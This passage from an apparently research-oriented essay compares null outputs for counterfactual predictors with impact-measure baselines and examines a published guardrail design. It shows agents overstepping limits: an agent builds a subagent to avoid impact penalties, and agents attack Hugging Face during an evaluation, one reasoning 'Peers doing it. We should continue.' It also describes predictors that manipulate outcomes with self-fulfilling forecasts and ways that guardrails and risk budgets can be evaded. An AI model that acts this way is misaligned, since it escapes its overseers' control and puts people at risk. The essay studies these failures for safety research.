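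Having several predictors can also be an advantage. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) makes predictors compete instead of hiding their answers from people. One of its examples is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A predictor that maximises its accuracy will announce exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and most die. Asking for a separate prediction for each treatment isn't enough, because the predictor can falsely predict that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The doctors then withhold the care, so nobody tests that prediction.

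Hudson scores two or more predictors on their accuracy relative to one another. With two of them, the score for predictor i when the doctors choose treatment a is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ, qₐ) − s(pⱼ,ₐ, qₐ),

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, p is a predictor's forecast for that treatment, and q is the true distribution of outcomes. Steering the doctors toward a more predictable treatment makes both forecasts easier and leaves the difference unchanged. If one predictor lies about extra care, the other can gain by telling the truth and having the doctors choose it. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between treatments, every equilibrium leads to the best one. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, this training also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

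This approach needs no null output, but it doesn't estimate what would happen without a forecast. It covers only predictors scored together, so a company that publishes its own forecasts outside the competition can still influence the outcome.

### An agent that builds a helper

Impact measures can fail in a similar way, because another system can keep acting after the agent stops. Armstrong describes this problem for the stepwise-inaction baseline in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. If the agent builds a helper, known as a subagent, and then does nothing at every later step, the actual and reference worlds are identical from then on in a world without chance events. The penalty at those steps is therefore zero whatever the helper does, and the agent can be penalized only for building it.

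*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer treatment from 2020, describes a gridworld where this also goes unpenalized. The agent wants a robot to reach a blue button, and its attainable-utility penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. It assembles a second robot from parts, programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely, and switches it on. The agent's own route to the red button is no longer than before, so there is no penalty.

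Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, whether or not there is a subagent. With rollouts, the subagent is active in one simulated future and absent from the other. The agent then avoids a penalty only if the subagent never affects any of the additional rewards, and designers can choose those rewards to make this unlikely. She suggested including a reward for reaching any state except the one before the agent built the subagent.

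Armstrong objected that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which he suspected was impossible. Krakovna answered that designers only have to recognise the starting state. Armstrong's other objection seems harder to meet. To deter the agent from building a helper, the penalty for doing so must exceed the penalties for its other useful options. But a helper can control the additional rewards very precisely, so building one might incur a smaller penalty than doing the task in any other way.

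He also looked for a way around the rollouts. In *(In)action rollouts*, the helper behaves well as long as the agent follows the plan assumed in the penalty calculation. Once the agent signals, perhaps with a tiny action, that it is not following that plan, the helper knows it is in the real world and can ignore nearly all the restrictions. According to the longer treatment, this fails when the agent does nothing both in the rollout and in reality, because the helper can't tell the two apart. Both researchers came to describe the result as an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the helper.

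Even that baseline leaves a gap if the penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve. The agent can build a helper that won't take its orders, so the helper's power doesn't count as the agent's own. The penalty then restricts only doing something, which is weaker than restricting the ability to do it. Penalties that depend on the state of the world rather than the agent's abilities don't have this gap under the inaction baseline.

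### Reference worlds that move

Krakovna acknowledged that an agent might prefer to be judged by an inaction baseline. On a winding road, a driver who stops steering will crash, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise the agent at every bend for turning the wheel. The inaction baseline doesn't penalise those turns, and the agent can switch to it by building a helper to drive.

The time inconsistency that Armstrong raised about the car in Vika's post also comes from a moving reference world. It need not make the agent change its plans, because an agent that adds up a fixed penalty for each action in each state can foresee all the penalties and plan around them. The inconsistency is in what counts as damage, and it would affect the agent's choices if the agent recalculated the impact of its whole plan from a new baseline at every step. An inaction baseline has the same problem if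 the agent restarts it whenever it makes a new plan.

Moving the reference world makes a predictor's revisions foreseeable. Successive forecasts of one event in one world should change only in response to news, so nobody should be able to predict which way they will move. But under the this-answer-removed null, the predictor can give the bank a 5% chance of failure on Monday and already know that Tuesday's estimate will be 30%, because Monday's forecast will by then be part of the reference world. A reader who compares the two figures may think there has been other bad news about the bank. The all-answers-removed estimate stays at 5% unless somebody learns something new about the bank.

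### Is a second predictor like a subagent?

A narrow reference world fails for a second predictor in the same way as for a subagent. When one system stops, another carries on, so the comparison shows little or no difference. Second predictors and subagents are also hard to define for similar reasons. In his longer treatment, Armstrong asks how a programmed helper differs from a boulder that the agent has set rolling, since both can do only what their starting conditions determine. Rubi and Johannes have the same trouble saying which forecasting systems are oracles.

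The resemblance is closest when the second predictor is trained on the first one's answers. If the newspaper trains a copy on its predictor's published forecasts and runs the copy whenever the original gives no answer, removing the original's later answers changes almost nothing. The copy is a delayed effect of the original, just as a helper is a delayed effect of the agent that built it. A null that also removes the earlier answers would remove the copy, because the newspaper would have had nothing to train it on. The original might have an incentive to encourage such copies if its objective covered more than its current answer.

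A rival company's predictor is different because the first predictor didn't build it and gains nothing from it, and it appears in the supposed world however many of the first predictor's answers are missing. The rival is more like the hungry person in the sushi restaurant, whose behaviour the inaction baseline rightly leaves alone. If the newspaper wants to know how its own forecasts affect the bank, it should leave the rival's forecasts in. The rival's forecasts need to be removed only if the aim is to prevent the predictors from jointly settling on a self-fulfilling answer, and then the null has to cover the whole group.

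## What readers receive instead of the answer

After developers decide which answers to remove, they have to decide what readers receive instead. If people rely on the system, giving them nothing can do more harm than giving them the answer, even though nothing is the obvious replacement, just as doing nothing is the obvious default for an agent.

### When doing nothing means a crash

Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a bad default for an agent driving a car on a winding road. Under the stepwise-inaction baseline, the reference world contains a crash at every step. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway, or for crashing, because the baseline already includes a crash.

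They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that one is hard to define without referring to the task. Following the road is no use as a default for an agent that is cooking dinner, so designers would have to write a new default for every task.

A commenter called adamShimi noted under Krakovna's post that the baseline sometimes describes what should happen and sometimes describes something terrible, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. He asked whether an impact measure should therefore assign a value to the baseline, so that an agent would depart from a bad default but be penalized for changing a good one. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default and is used to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. To specify what should happen, people usually have to supply information about the particular environment, which impact measures are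 meant to avoid.

He answered that doing nothing when it kills someone feels different from doing nothing when it doesn't. Krakovna said that impact measures don't make this distinction. If nobody ever deploys an agent and someone dies, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. Her reply works well for an agent that never started, but less well for one that has already set a car moving.

The commenter also proposed comparing each option with the current state. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid being switched off. In the current state the agent is running and able to stay on, so letting people switch it off would count as a very large change.

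Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default at each step. This policy would represent roughly what normally happens, and the penalty would apply to the more capable agent's departures from it. A mediocre driver stays on the road without spilling the coffee, so spilled coffee would count as damage again. But somebody has to train the mediocre driver and decide what counts as normal driving, which would bring back the human input that Krakovna wanted to avoid.

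### A comet and a harbour

For some questions, giving no answer is harmless. Suppose an astronomy club asks a predictor how bright a comet will be in May. The comet's brightness doesn't depend on what the members receive, so every null output leads to the same estimate.

Now suppose a harbour master asks every evening how many boats will need rescue the next day, to decide how many crews to put on duty. The predictor's answer goes on a notice board, where the fishers read it too. The board carries a figure only when the predictor expects trouble, so the fishers have learned to take an empty board as a sign of fair weather. One evening a storm is coming. The harbour has 100 boats, and one in five of those that sail will need rescue. The numbers are invented:

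| What the fishers find on the board | Boats that sail | Boats that need rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 18 |
| A refusal to answer | 40 | 8 |
| A notice of a technical fault | 60 | 12 |
| The yearly average, one rescue a day | 90 | 18 |
| A forecast by the harbour's own forecaster, who recognises seven storms in ten | 34 on average | 6.8 on average |
| An order closing the harbour | 0 | 0 |

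The last column gives the correct answer to the counterfactual query under each null. If the null is an empty board, the predictor answers 18. When that figure is posted, only 10 boats sail and 2 need rescue. The forecast turns out wrong, which is the desired result. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

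An order closing the harbour misleads readers just as the deposit guarantee does in the bank example. The predictor correctly answers zero, the fishers take this to mean fair weather, and 18 boats need rescue with no crews on duty. Krakovna chooses what happens by default over what should happen, and this therefore seems right for predictors too when the removal is only a supposition, because nobody actually faces the empty board and the worse default warns readers better.

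Real erasures change this, because the fishers then see an empty board. If the operators erase 1% of answers, one storm in a hundred will arrive without a warning, and 18 boats will need rescue instead of 2. For these erasures, the harbour's own forecaster is a much safer null for the fishers than silence.

An empty board also has the same fault as the crash baseline when used to judge an answer. Suppose a careless forecast leads 60 boats to sail, and 12 need rescue. The forecast prevented six rescues compared with an empty board, but caused about five compared with the harbour's own forecaster. Bengio and colleagues propose their guardrail on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which isn't true in this harbour.

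Silence is dangerous here because the fishers depend on the board. If the service had never existed, they would watch the sky and their barometers, and fewer would sail into the storm. An all-answers-removed null describes that situation, much as the inaction baseline describes a car that never left the garage.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a test for questions where silence and an answer come to the same thing. It belongs to their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list L of answers that people have judged safe. People always read its choice. The list includes a blank, ∅, which stands for no output. A question passes the test if

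argmax 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax 𝔼[R(o′)],

where o is the oracle's actual output, R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, and both sides pick the best o′ in L. In other words, the answer that best describes the world after a blank must also be the best one to give.

Suppose the harbour has two channels, the north one is rougher, and the harbour master asks the oracle which will have more rescues. If the fishers receive a blank, they use both channels equally, so the correct answer is north. But if they read the answer "north", they all sail south and the rescues happen there, so the question fails. A question about which channel will have higher waves passes, because the waves don't depend on what the fishers read. Asking about the weather instead of the boats therefore avoids some of the difficulty. A bank run can't be handled this way, because it consists of the depositors' own reactions.

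### Six candidates

The main candidates differ in more than their effect on the outcome. Some don't exist for every question, and some are hard to use when an automatic system has to score real erasures:

| Null output | What readers infer | Does it move the outcome? | Defined for every question? | Usable for scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Whatever silence usually means | Yes, if people rely on answers | Yes | Yes, if chance decides when it appears |
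| Explicit refusal | Danger or ignorance, depending on the wording | Often | Yes | Yes, if chance decides and the wording is fixed |
| Error notice | An accident, if they believe it | Often | Yes | Yes, but the notice is untrue |
| Fixed base rate | This is an ordinary case | Yes, as any forecast can | No, new kinds of event have none | Yes, if operators set it in advance |
| Weaker model's or person's forecast | That forecaster's opinion | Yes, as any forecast can | Mostly | Yes, if the forecaster can't see the removed answer |
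| Predefined mitigating action | Somebody expects harm | Yes, by design | No, each harm needs its own action | Only if somebody really takes the action |

An explicit refusal is several different nulls, because its wording can change what readers do. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of how language models decline to answer, lists five kinds of wording: a statement that the model can't help, an objection to the question, several views with none chosen, a warning of a risk, and a statement that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. A fisher who reads that the predictor lacks data may sail anyway, but one who reads that an answer would be too risky will probably stay in port.

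If the predictor chooses when to refuse or how to word the refusal, it could use the refusal to steer people, just as it could use an answer. Models are also bad at judging when to refuse. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that large models tend to give wrong answers instead of declining when they have too little information. It is therefore better for a separate program to insert a fixed text.

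An error notice avoids hinting at danger only while readers believe it. It is a lie if the answer was erased deliberately, and readers will soon suspect another reason if a service reports a fault in one of every hundred answers. Those who do believe the notice will expect a repair and ask again, which brings back the problem of later answers.

Readers treat a fixed base rate as a forecast, even though it looks neutral. In the bank-run formula, the chance of a run is always within about eight percentage points of the printed figure, so the predictor's estimate mostly reflects the figure the newspaper's staff chose. A base rate is therefore a poor replacement for the removed answer for strongly self-fulfilling events, although it is harmless where forecasts have little effect.

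Rubi and Johannes still see an advantage in their simpler oracle with fixed probabilities. Because it answers in place of the removed oracle, users have less reason to look for another system, and the hypothetical world stays close to the real one. It also gives the predictor a definite starting point, so the predictor doesn't have to search for a self-fulfilling answer. They warn that the main oracle must have no control over how its replacement works, but they think it could be quite easy to specify a particular model.

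A weaker model or a human forecaster can replace the missing answer with figures that vary from case to case. This resembles Turner's less capable default policy. It suits services that people depend on, because somebody still warns the fishers about most storms. It also changes how operators should measure the harm of a missing answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that when a declined case passes to another decision maker, what matters is the whole system's output. A fixed penalty for declining makes sense only if the replacement does equally badly in every case. The harbour's forecaster does well on an ordinary storm and badly on one he fails to recognise, so a single penalty would mislead operators.

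But a weaker forecast used as the null still affects the predictor's answer. If a newspaper columnist gives the bank a 75% chance of a run, a predictor with the column as its null will answer 77.2% under the bank-run formula, and readers may take this as independent confirmation of the columnist's view. The newspaper should at least tell readers which forecast the estimate assumes.

Of the possible replacements, a mitigating action depends most on the question. Closing the harbour prevents the need for rescues but does nothing to help a bank, and a question about the price of wheat may have no matching action at all. Scoring is also disruptive, because operators who erase 1% of answers would have to close the harbour on about one day in a hundred, usually in good weather. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the symbol for "no prediction" can trigger a safe fallback policy. The symbol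 then stands for different replacements in different systems, so a query that uses it is incomplete unless the fallback is also specified.

### What people infer from silence

Like a predictor that conditions on a missing answer, readers can treat the gap as evidence. Suppose again that 10% of banks are weak, and that a newspaper withholds a forecast whenever printing it could start a run. This happens for 90% of weak banks and 5% of sound ones. Depositors who know the policy and find no forecast can work out that

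odds of a weak bank after silence = odds before × (withholding rate for weak banks / withholding rate for sound banks).

The odds that the bank is weak start at 1 to 9. The ratio of the rates is 18, so the odds become 2 to 1, and the probability rises from 10% to 67%. Withholding the forecast could therefore easily start a run, which the newspaper was trying to prevent.

If the erasure is random, the ratio is 1, so the chance that the bank is weak stays at 10%. Depositors still lack a forecast, though, and may act differently as a result.

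This works only if readers can distinguish an erasure from ordinary silence. In the harbour, an empty board normally means fair weather. Suppose storms come on one day in twenty, and the operators erase 1% of storm warnings. A fisher who sees an empty board will put the chance of a storm at about 1 in 1,900. So when the operators erase a warning, even one chosen at random, the fishers get a false all-clear. A visible symbol for a missing answer would prevent this.

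Lukyanov (2025), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, studies silence in a formal model. Two experts each make a forecast and later revise it. Before the second expert revises hers, a platform may show her the first expert's forecast. It does so with probability α if the two forecasts agree and δ if they disagree. If she hears nothing, her odds that the other expert agreed are multiplied by

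(1 − α) / (1 − δ).

If α and δ are equal, she learns nothing from silence. This includes complete secrecy, where both are zero. But if the platform shows 60% of agreements and no disagreements, and she first thought the two equally likely, silence lowers her estimate of the chance of agreement from 50% to 29%.

Lukyanov's platform uses this effect on purpose. Its experts want to seem competent, so a less able expert may ignore new evidence against her first forecast when she sees that a colleague agreed with it. Under certain conditions, the policy that leads to the most accurate decisions shows some agreements and no disagreements. When the platform shows her nothing, she doubts her forecast just enough to follow the new evidence. In one example, this policy produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing everything. Lukyanov's experts know the platform's rule and reason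 perfectly about it, but depositors may have to guess the newspaper's rule, so they could draw a weaker conclusion from a missing forecast or a much more alarming one.

When a service both erases forecasts at random and withholds some deliberately, readers can also mistake an erasure for a warning. If the newspaper erases 1% of its remaining forecasts at random and leaves the same blank in both cases, a blank implies a 63% chance that the bank is weak. Depositors at a sound bank may then panic because of an erasure. The scoring system records the outcome, and the predictor learns to forecast withdrawals that the blank itself caused.

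The newspaper could mark random erasures clearly, for example by holding a public draw. Marked blanks would then be harmless, but every unmarked blank would still raise the depositors' estimate to 67%. It could instead make deliberate withholding less revealing by also withholding harmless forecasts. To bring the depositors' estimate down to 20%, it would have to withhold about 39% of the forecasts it could otherwise print safely.

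Database researchers face the same problem when deciding which questions about private records to answer. Suppose a company reveals that three employees earn 15 units in total but refuses to reveal the highest salary because doing so would expose what each of them earns. The highest salary would expose this only if all three earn 5, so the refusal also reveals their salaries. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a solution called simulatable auditing. The system uses the questions and its earlier answers to decide whether to refuse, without looking at the true answer to the new question. The person asking could work out the same decision, so a refusal adds no information about the data.

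A newspaper could follow this rule by refusing every question about whether a particular bank will fail. Depositors would learn nothing about their own bank from the refusal, but the newspaper would have to withhold the forecasts it could have safely printed about sound banks.

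## Withholding harmful answers: both inaction baselines in one design

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. The guardrail compares releasing one answer with withholding it, and a separate measure compares the whole service with one that withholds everything. The reference worlds in these comparisons closely resemble the stepwise-inaction and inaction baselines, respectively. This parallel is an inference, as Bengio and colleagues don't draw it.

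### Training without feedback from the answers

The counterfactual oracle earns its reward only from hidden answers, but Bengio and colleagues' predictor doesn't need them because its developers never train it on the effects of the answers they release. It learns from a fixed set of records, and the correct answer to each question is the probability that follows from those records and a broad set of starting assumptions. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, calls this property consequence invariance in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and says the predictor has no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause.

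Besides limiting rewards, the rule says developers may not use the effects of released answers to rank versions of the predictor or decide which to keep. This excludes the common practice of judging forecasters by whether their published forecasts came true. In the bank-run example, a predictor that always printed 90% would build an excellent record by causing runs.

The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers because the guardrail depends on those forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the predictor first learn explanations of past records and then use them to predict the future, while the training software prevents errors in those predictions from changing the explanations.

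They define consequence invariance formally in terms of symmetry. Suppose somebody rearranges the possible futures without changing the past or the probabilities that the starting assumptions give. If σ is the rearrangement and Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability of y given x, a consequence-invariant predictor satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Their example is a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's released forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter by choosing among them. To bring the counter to +5, it could forecast 75% whenever the counter is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

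Swapping left and right doesn't change the starting assumptions, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two directions alike. If it forecasts 75% at −3, it must forecast 25% at +3. It therefore can't steer the counter toward +5, which would require forecasting 75% at both positions. It could still steer toward zero, because that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and say that consequence invariance is hard to confirm from a predictor's answers alone, though they think developers can build it into the training objective.

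The 2026 design uses a null output only after training, when the guardrail decides whether to release an answer. With a counterfactual oracle, by contrast, whatever people receive after an erasure affects the outcomes that the oracle learns to predict.

### Two comparisons with silence

Software around the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses which figure to release. When an answer fails the test, the guardrail replaces it with the symbol "no prediction", which the predictor itself never gives as an answer. In this design, the symbol counts as an intervention, just as a released figure does.

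Let H be a harmful event that people have defined in advance, such as the failure of a bank. Let c be the circumstances at the time, A the answer to the current question, q the figure that the scaffold wants to release, and ∅ the symbol for "no prediction". All other answers follow their usual rule. The guardrail's comparison can be written as

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(A = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(A = ∅)),

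where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), also called the log-odds. The guardrail releases the answer only if Δ is no greater than a threshold, α.

Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105. This raises a 0.1% risk to about 0.11% and a 50% risk to about 52.5%. The same threshold therefore allows a much larger absolute increase when the risk is already high.

The system-level measure compares the whole guarded service with constant abstention, in which every question receives ∅:

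a = logit P(H | do(all answers follow the guardrail)) − logit P(H | do(all answers = ∅)).

Developers choose a limit for a, and Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded service exceeds that limit. The guardrail decides on each answer using the predictor's own estimates, without calculating the system-level measure, which is a standard for judging the service as a whole.

| | Guardrail | System-level measure |
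|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers in the reference world | Stand | Missing |
| Current answer | Missing | Missing |
| Later answers | Follow the usual rule | Missing |
| Closest baseline | Stepwise inaction | Inaction |

The match is weakest for later answers. In an inaction rollout, the agent does nothing after the current step, but in the guardrail's comparison the service keeps answering. This is closer to simulating what the agent plans to do next, as Lindner and colleagues wanted.

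It also helps with cases like Krakovna's open door. Suppose an engineer asks how to disconnect a boiler's safety valve for cleaning and will then ask how to reconnect it. Under an inaction rollout, the first answer would count as causing an explosion, because the engineer never receives the second. The guardrail can take the second answer into account and release both. But if it wrongly predicts that the engineer will come back, it will release the first answer and the boiler's safety valve will stay disconnected.

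Constant abstention also differs from a world without the predictor, because the service still exists and people who consult it always get a blank. This is closer to Krakovna and colleagues' agent that is present but does nothing than to Armstrong and Levinstein's AI that was never switched on. The measure covers only the current version of the predictor, so the effects of earlier versions' answers remain in both worlds it compares.

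An impact measure also differs from the guardrail in penalising many kinds of change, because its designers hoped to avoid listing harms. The guardrail considers only H, so someone has to define H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher one is enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and the predictor is never trained to satisfy it.

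An impact measure multiplies its penalty by a weight, β, so an agent may accept a large penalty for a sufficiently valuable task. The guardrail uses a threshold instead, so an answer that fails its test stays hidden however useful it would be.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% if the service never answers, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.1. The service releases a hundred answers, and each adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm. Every answer passes the test. If the effects add up, the risk grows as follows:

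| Answers released | Total increase in log-odds | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 12.9% |

The guardrail would do no better if the predictor knew from the beginning that all hundred answers would appear. Each time, it would compare a risk of 12.9% with one of 12.4%. The other 99 answers are on both sides of the comparison, so the difference in log-odds would still be only 0.05. The guardrail would have an estimate of the total danger, but its rule considers only how much the current answer adds.

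A ceiling on the total risk would catch this. If the guardrail counted only the answers released so far, a ceiling of 1% would stop the service after 46 answers. But a ceiling would also block a storm warning on a day when the risk was already above 1%, even if the warning reduced that risk. The guardrail avoids that mistake by using a difference in risk.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. They treat the safety of the whole service as an additional assumption, even if the predictor gives perfectly honest probabilities, and developers must check that assumption for the specific harm and use of the system. Developers must also establish how the changes from single answers combine. If they know this and the service runs for a limited time, they can divide the total allowance among the answers, using either a fixed threshold for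 each answer or a running risk budget.

Such an allowance is hard to divide among many answers. With a limit of 0.5 for the whole service, a hundred answers could add 0.005 each, but a million could add only 0.0000005 each. At a background risk of 0.1%, the smaller allowance is a change in probability of about half a billionth, and no predictor of social events is likely to be that accurate. A running budget avoids such a tiny threshold, but the first ten answers that add 0.05 each would use it up, and later questions would receive a blank, however important.

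Retraining could bring the problem back on a larger scale. If each new version has its own limit of 0.5, the harm done by earlier versions becomes part of the next one's background. Ten versions could each stay within the limit and together raise the risk from 0.1% to 12.9%. An inaction baseline has the same problem if designers restart it, because it no longer counts what happened before the restart.

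The guardrail's assumption about later answers creates another gap. Suppose any one of a series of forecasts would be enough to start a bank run. On the assumption that the newspaper will print tomorrow's forecast anyway, withholding today's makes little difference, so the guardrail lets it through. This reasoning fails if there is a final forecast, because the guardrail would withhold that one if none had appeared before it. It should then also withhold the one before that, and so on back to the first. If there is no final forecast, the rule can be consistent both with releasing all of them and with withholding all of them.

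Bengio and colleagues' main theorem addresses a different danger, that training produces a predictor whose errors let harmful answers through. The theorem groups predictors by their score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

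They expect R to be small because serious harm would usually require many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors in a group made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure only illustrates the scale, because the theorem doesn't assume independence and nobody can calculate R or C in practice.

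The rarity of coordinated errors does not protect against a hundred small releases, because the total risk can grow to 12.9% even when the predictor estimates each effect correctly and the guardrail applies its rule correctly. If that exceeds the limit, even the honest predictor counts as dangerous under the system-level measure, so the theorem is reassuring only if the honest predictor is safe to use.

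The same difficulty arises if the predictor checks the actions of other AI systems, as LawZero recommends. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. In late May, OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised communication between agents but didn't recognise the wider risk. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

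If a guardrail evaluated each agent's contribution separately, taking the others as given, each might appear to make little difference. Lu and Bengio want monitoring that combines evidence from many actions and can interrupt a system or refer a decision to a person. Such monitoring could track the total as well as each increase. Bengio and colleagues' safety result covers a single predictor, and they leave open whether it would hold if several interacted.

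### One answer's benefit and another's harm

The system-level measure counts the total, but it also lets good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose H is the failure of any bank in a country this year. A newspaper's service releases forty forecasts about individual banks, each adding 0.05 to the log-odds of H. It also tells a regulator about a flaw in the payment system, and fixing the flaw lowers the log-odds by 2. If the effects add up, the results are:

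| What the service releases | Total change in log-odds | Chance that a bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.1% |
| The forty forecasts | +2 | 0.73% |
| The answer to the regulator | −2 | 0.014% |
| All forty-one answers | 0 | 0.1% |

The forecasts multiply the odds of a failure by more than seven, whether or not the regulator receives its answer. The safest choice is to help the regulator and withhold the forecasts. The system-level measure doesn't show this, because it rates releasing everything as no worse than constant abstention when the benefit of helping the regulator offsets the harm from the forecasts. Counting a negative total as zero wouldn't help, because the two effects have already cancelled in the total.

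The cancellation resembles offsetting, but an agent offsets to raise its reward, and this design doesn't reward the predictor for balancing one answer against another. Its developers never train it to lower the system-level measure, and doing so would break their rule against using consequences in training. The guardrail doesn't balance answers against each other either. When it checks a forecast, the regulator's answer is in both worlds it compares, so that answer doesn't count in the forecast's favor. A single answer can still pass because its own benefits outweigh its own harms.

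A running risk budget, whose details Bengio and colleagues leave to future work, could create the missing incentive. Suppose developers let answers that reduce risk add to the budget. After helping the regulator, the scaffold would have an extra allowance of 2, enough for forty risky forecasts. Giving those forecasts would return the chance of a bank failure to 0.1%, and the public would lose the whole benefit of the regulator's answer. The scaffold can be an agent with goals, even though the predictor isn't, so a reward for answering more questions would give it a reason to use the whole allowance.

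Developers could prevent this by deducting each increase in risk from the budget and adding nothing back for decreases. The forty forecasts would then use 2 of the budget, and the regulator's answer would use none. But this would weaken the incentive to correct mistakes. If a misleading forecast raises the risk and a correction lowers it again, the correction would pass the guardrail, but the scaffold would regain none of its budget by issuing it. Similarly, the stepwise-inaction baseline gives an agent no reason to close a door it has opened.

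The definition of H also affects which benefits and dangers can cancel out. If H covers the whole country, a benefit to one bank can hide a danger to another. Bengio and colleagues' theorem applies to any harmful event that developers choose, so developers could set a separate limit for each bank. Defining more events reduces cancellation, but a forecast that slightly endangers one bank may then exceed that bank's limit even if it greatly helps twenty others.

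### When withholding is the riskier option

Both comparisons depend on withholding being the conservative option, which Bengio and colleagues make a condition of the guardrail. Withholding isn't conservative in the harbour case, or when it leaves a self-driving car without steering instructions on a bend.

A guardrail can also undermine the condition, because depositors learn to treat selective silence as a warning. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 20% if the newspaper prints today's forecast. The change in log-odds depends on what the newspaper compares this with:

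| Reference world | Chance of a run | Change if the newspaper prints the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A blank today, other forecasts as usual | 25% | −0.29 |
| A columnist's forecast instead | 10% | +0.81 |
| No forecasts from the service at any time | 5% | +1.56 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail releases the forecast because a blank would be even more alarming. That is the right decision if the newspaper can only print the forecast or leave a blank. But the comparison with the columnist shows that a safer replacement was available, and the comparison with no forecasts at all shows that the policy of selective withholding makes the bank less safe and leaves depositors worse off than they would be without the service.

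Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining when the predictor is very uncertain about a safety-critical question. This advice depends on the same condition, so it wouldn't suit the harbour.

In Lu and Bengio's broader design, the surrounding software can release or withhold an answer, require further checks, ask a person to decide, or switch to a safer fallback. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. Not installing the patch leaves the vulnerability open, so inaction is risky too. Waiting for a person to approve the patch also leaves it open, though perhaps only for an hour. The guardrail would need to compare installing the patch with whichever of these will actually happen if it blocks the installation.

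Any such comparison requires causal knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the wider Scientist AI plan in 2025. A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, criticises that plan for expecting a system to learn causes without acting. According to the post, a system can't identify the correct causal model from data unless it can also experiment or make causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that a system relying on such assumptions would only index existing human knowledge.

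The post's objection applies to the guardrail, which the post doesn't discuss, because the guardrail depends on what difference an answer makes. The author also warns that an accurate answer to a question about curing cancer might include building an AI agent. The guardrail could withhold that answer only if the predictor forecast the danger and the definition of H included it.

Developers could check some of the guardrail's estimates by withholding answers at random and comparing what happens with and without them. This works well for large effects on common events, but each answer in the hundred-release example raises a risk only from 0.1% to about 0.105%. Developers would need about six million similar cases with the answer and six million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

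## Answers that allow for their own effects, and the null output they still need

Heitzig has a more basic objection to counterfactual queries than the difficulty of choosing a null output. The forecast they produce is for a world where the answer never appeared, which is not the world its readers live in. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so Heitzig accepts this influence and wants the answers to allow for it.

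### The wrong-world objection

His example is the founder of a startup, who reacts to a forecast of the company's success. If the oracle announces the probability p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36) × (3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

| Announced chance of success | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 54.2% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 85.5% |
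| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer. A counterfactual query with a refusal as its null output then gives 40%. But when the founder reads this figure, the chance falls to 30.8%. A lender who should lend only if the chance of success is above 35% would make a bad loan by trusting the forecast.

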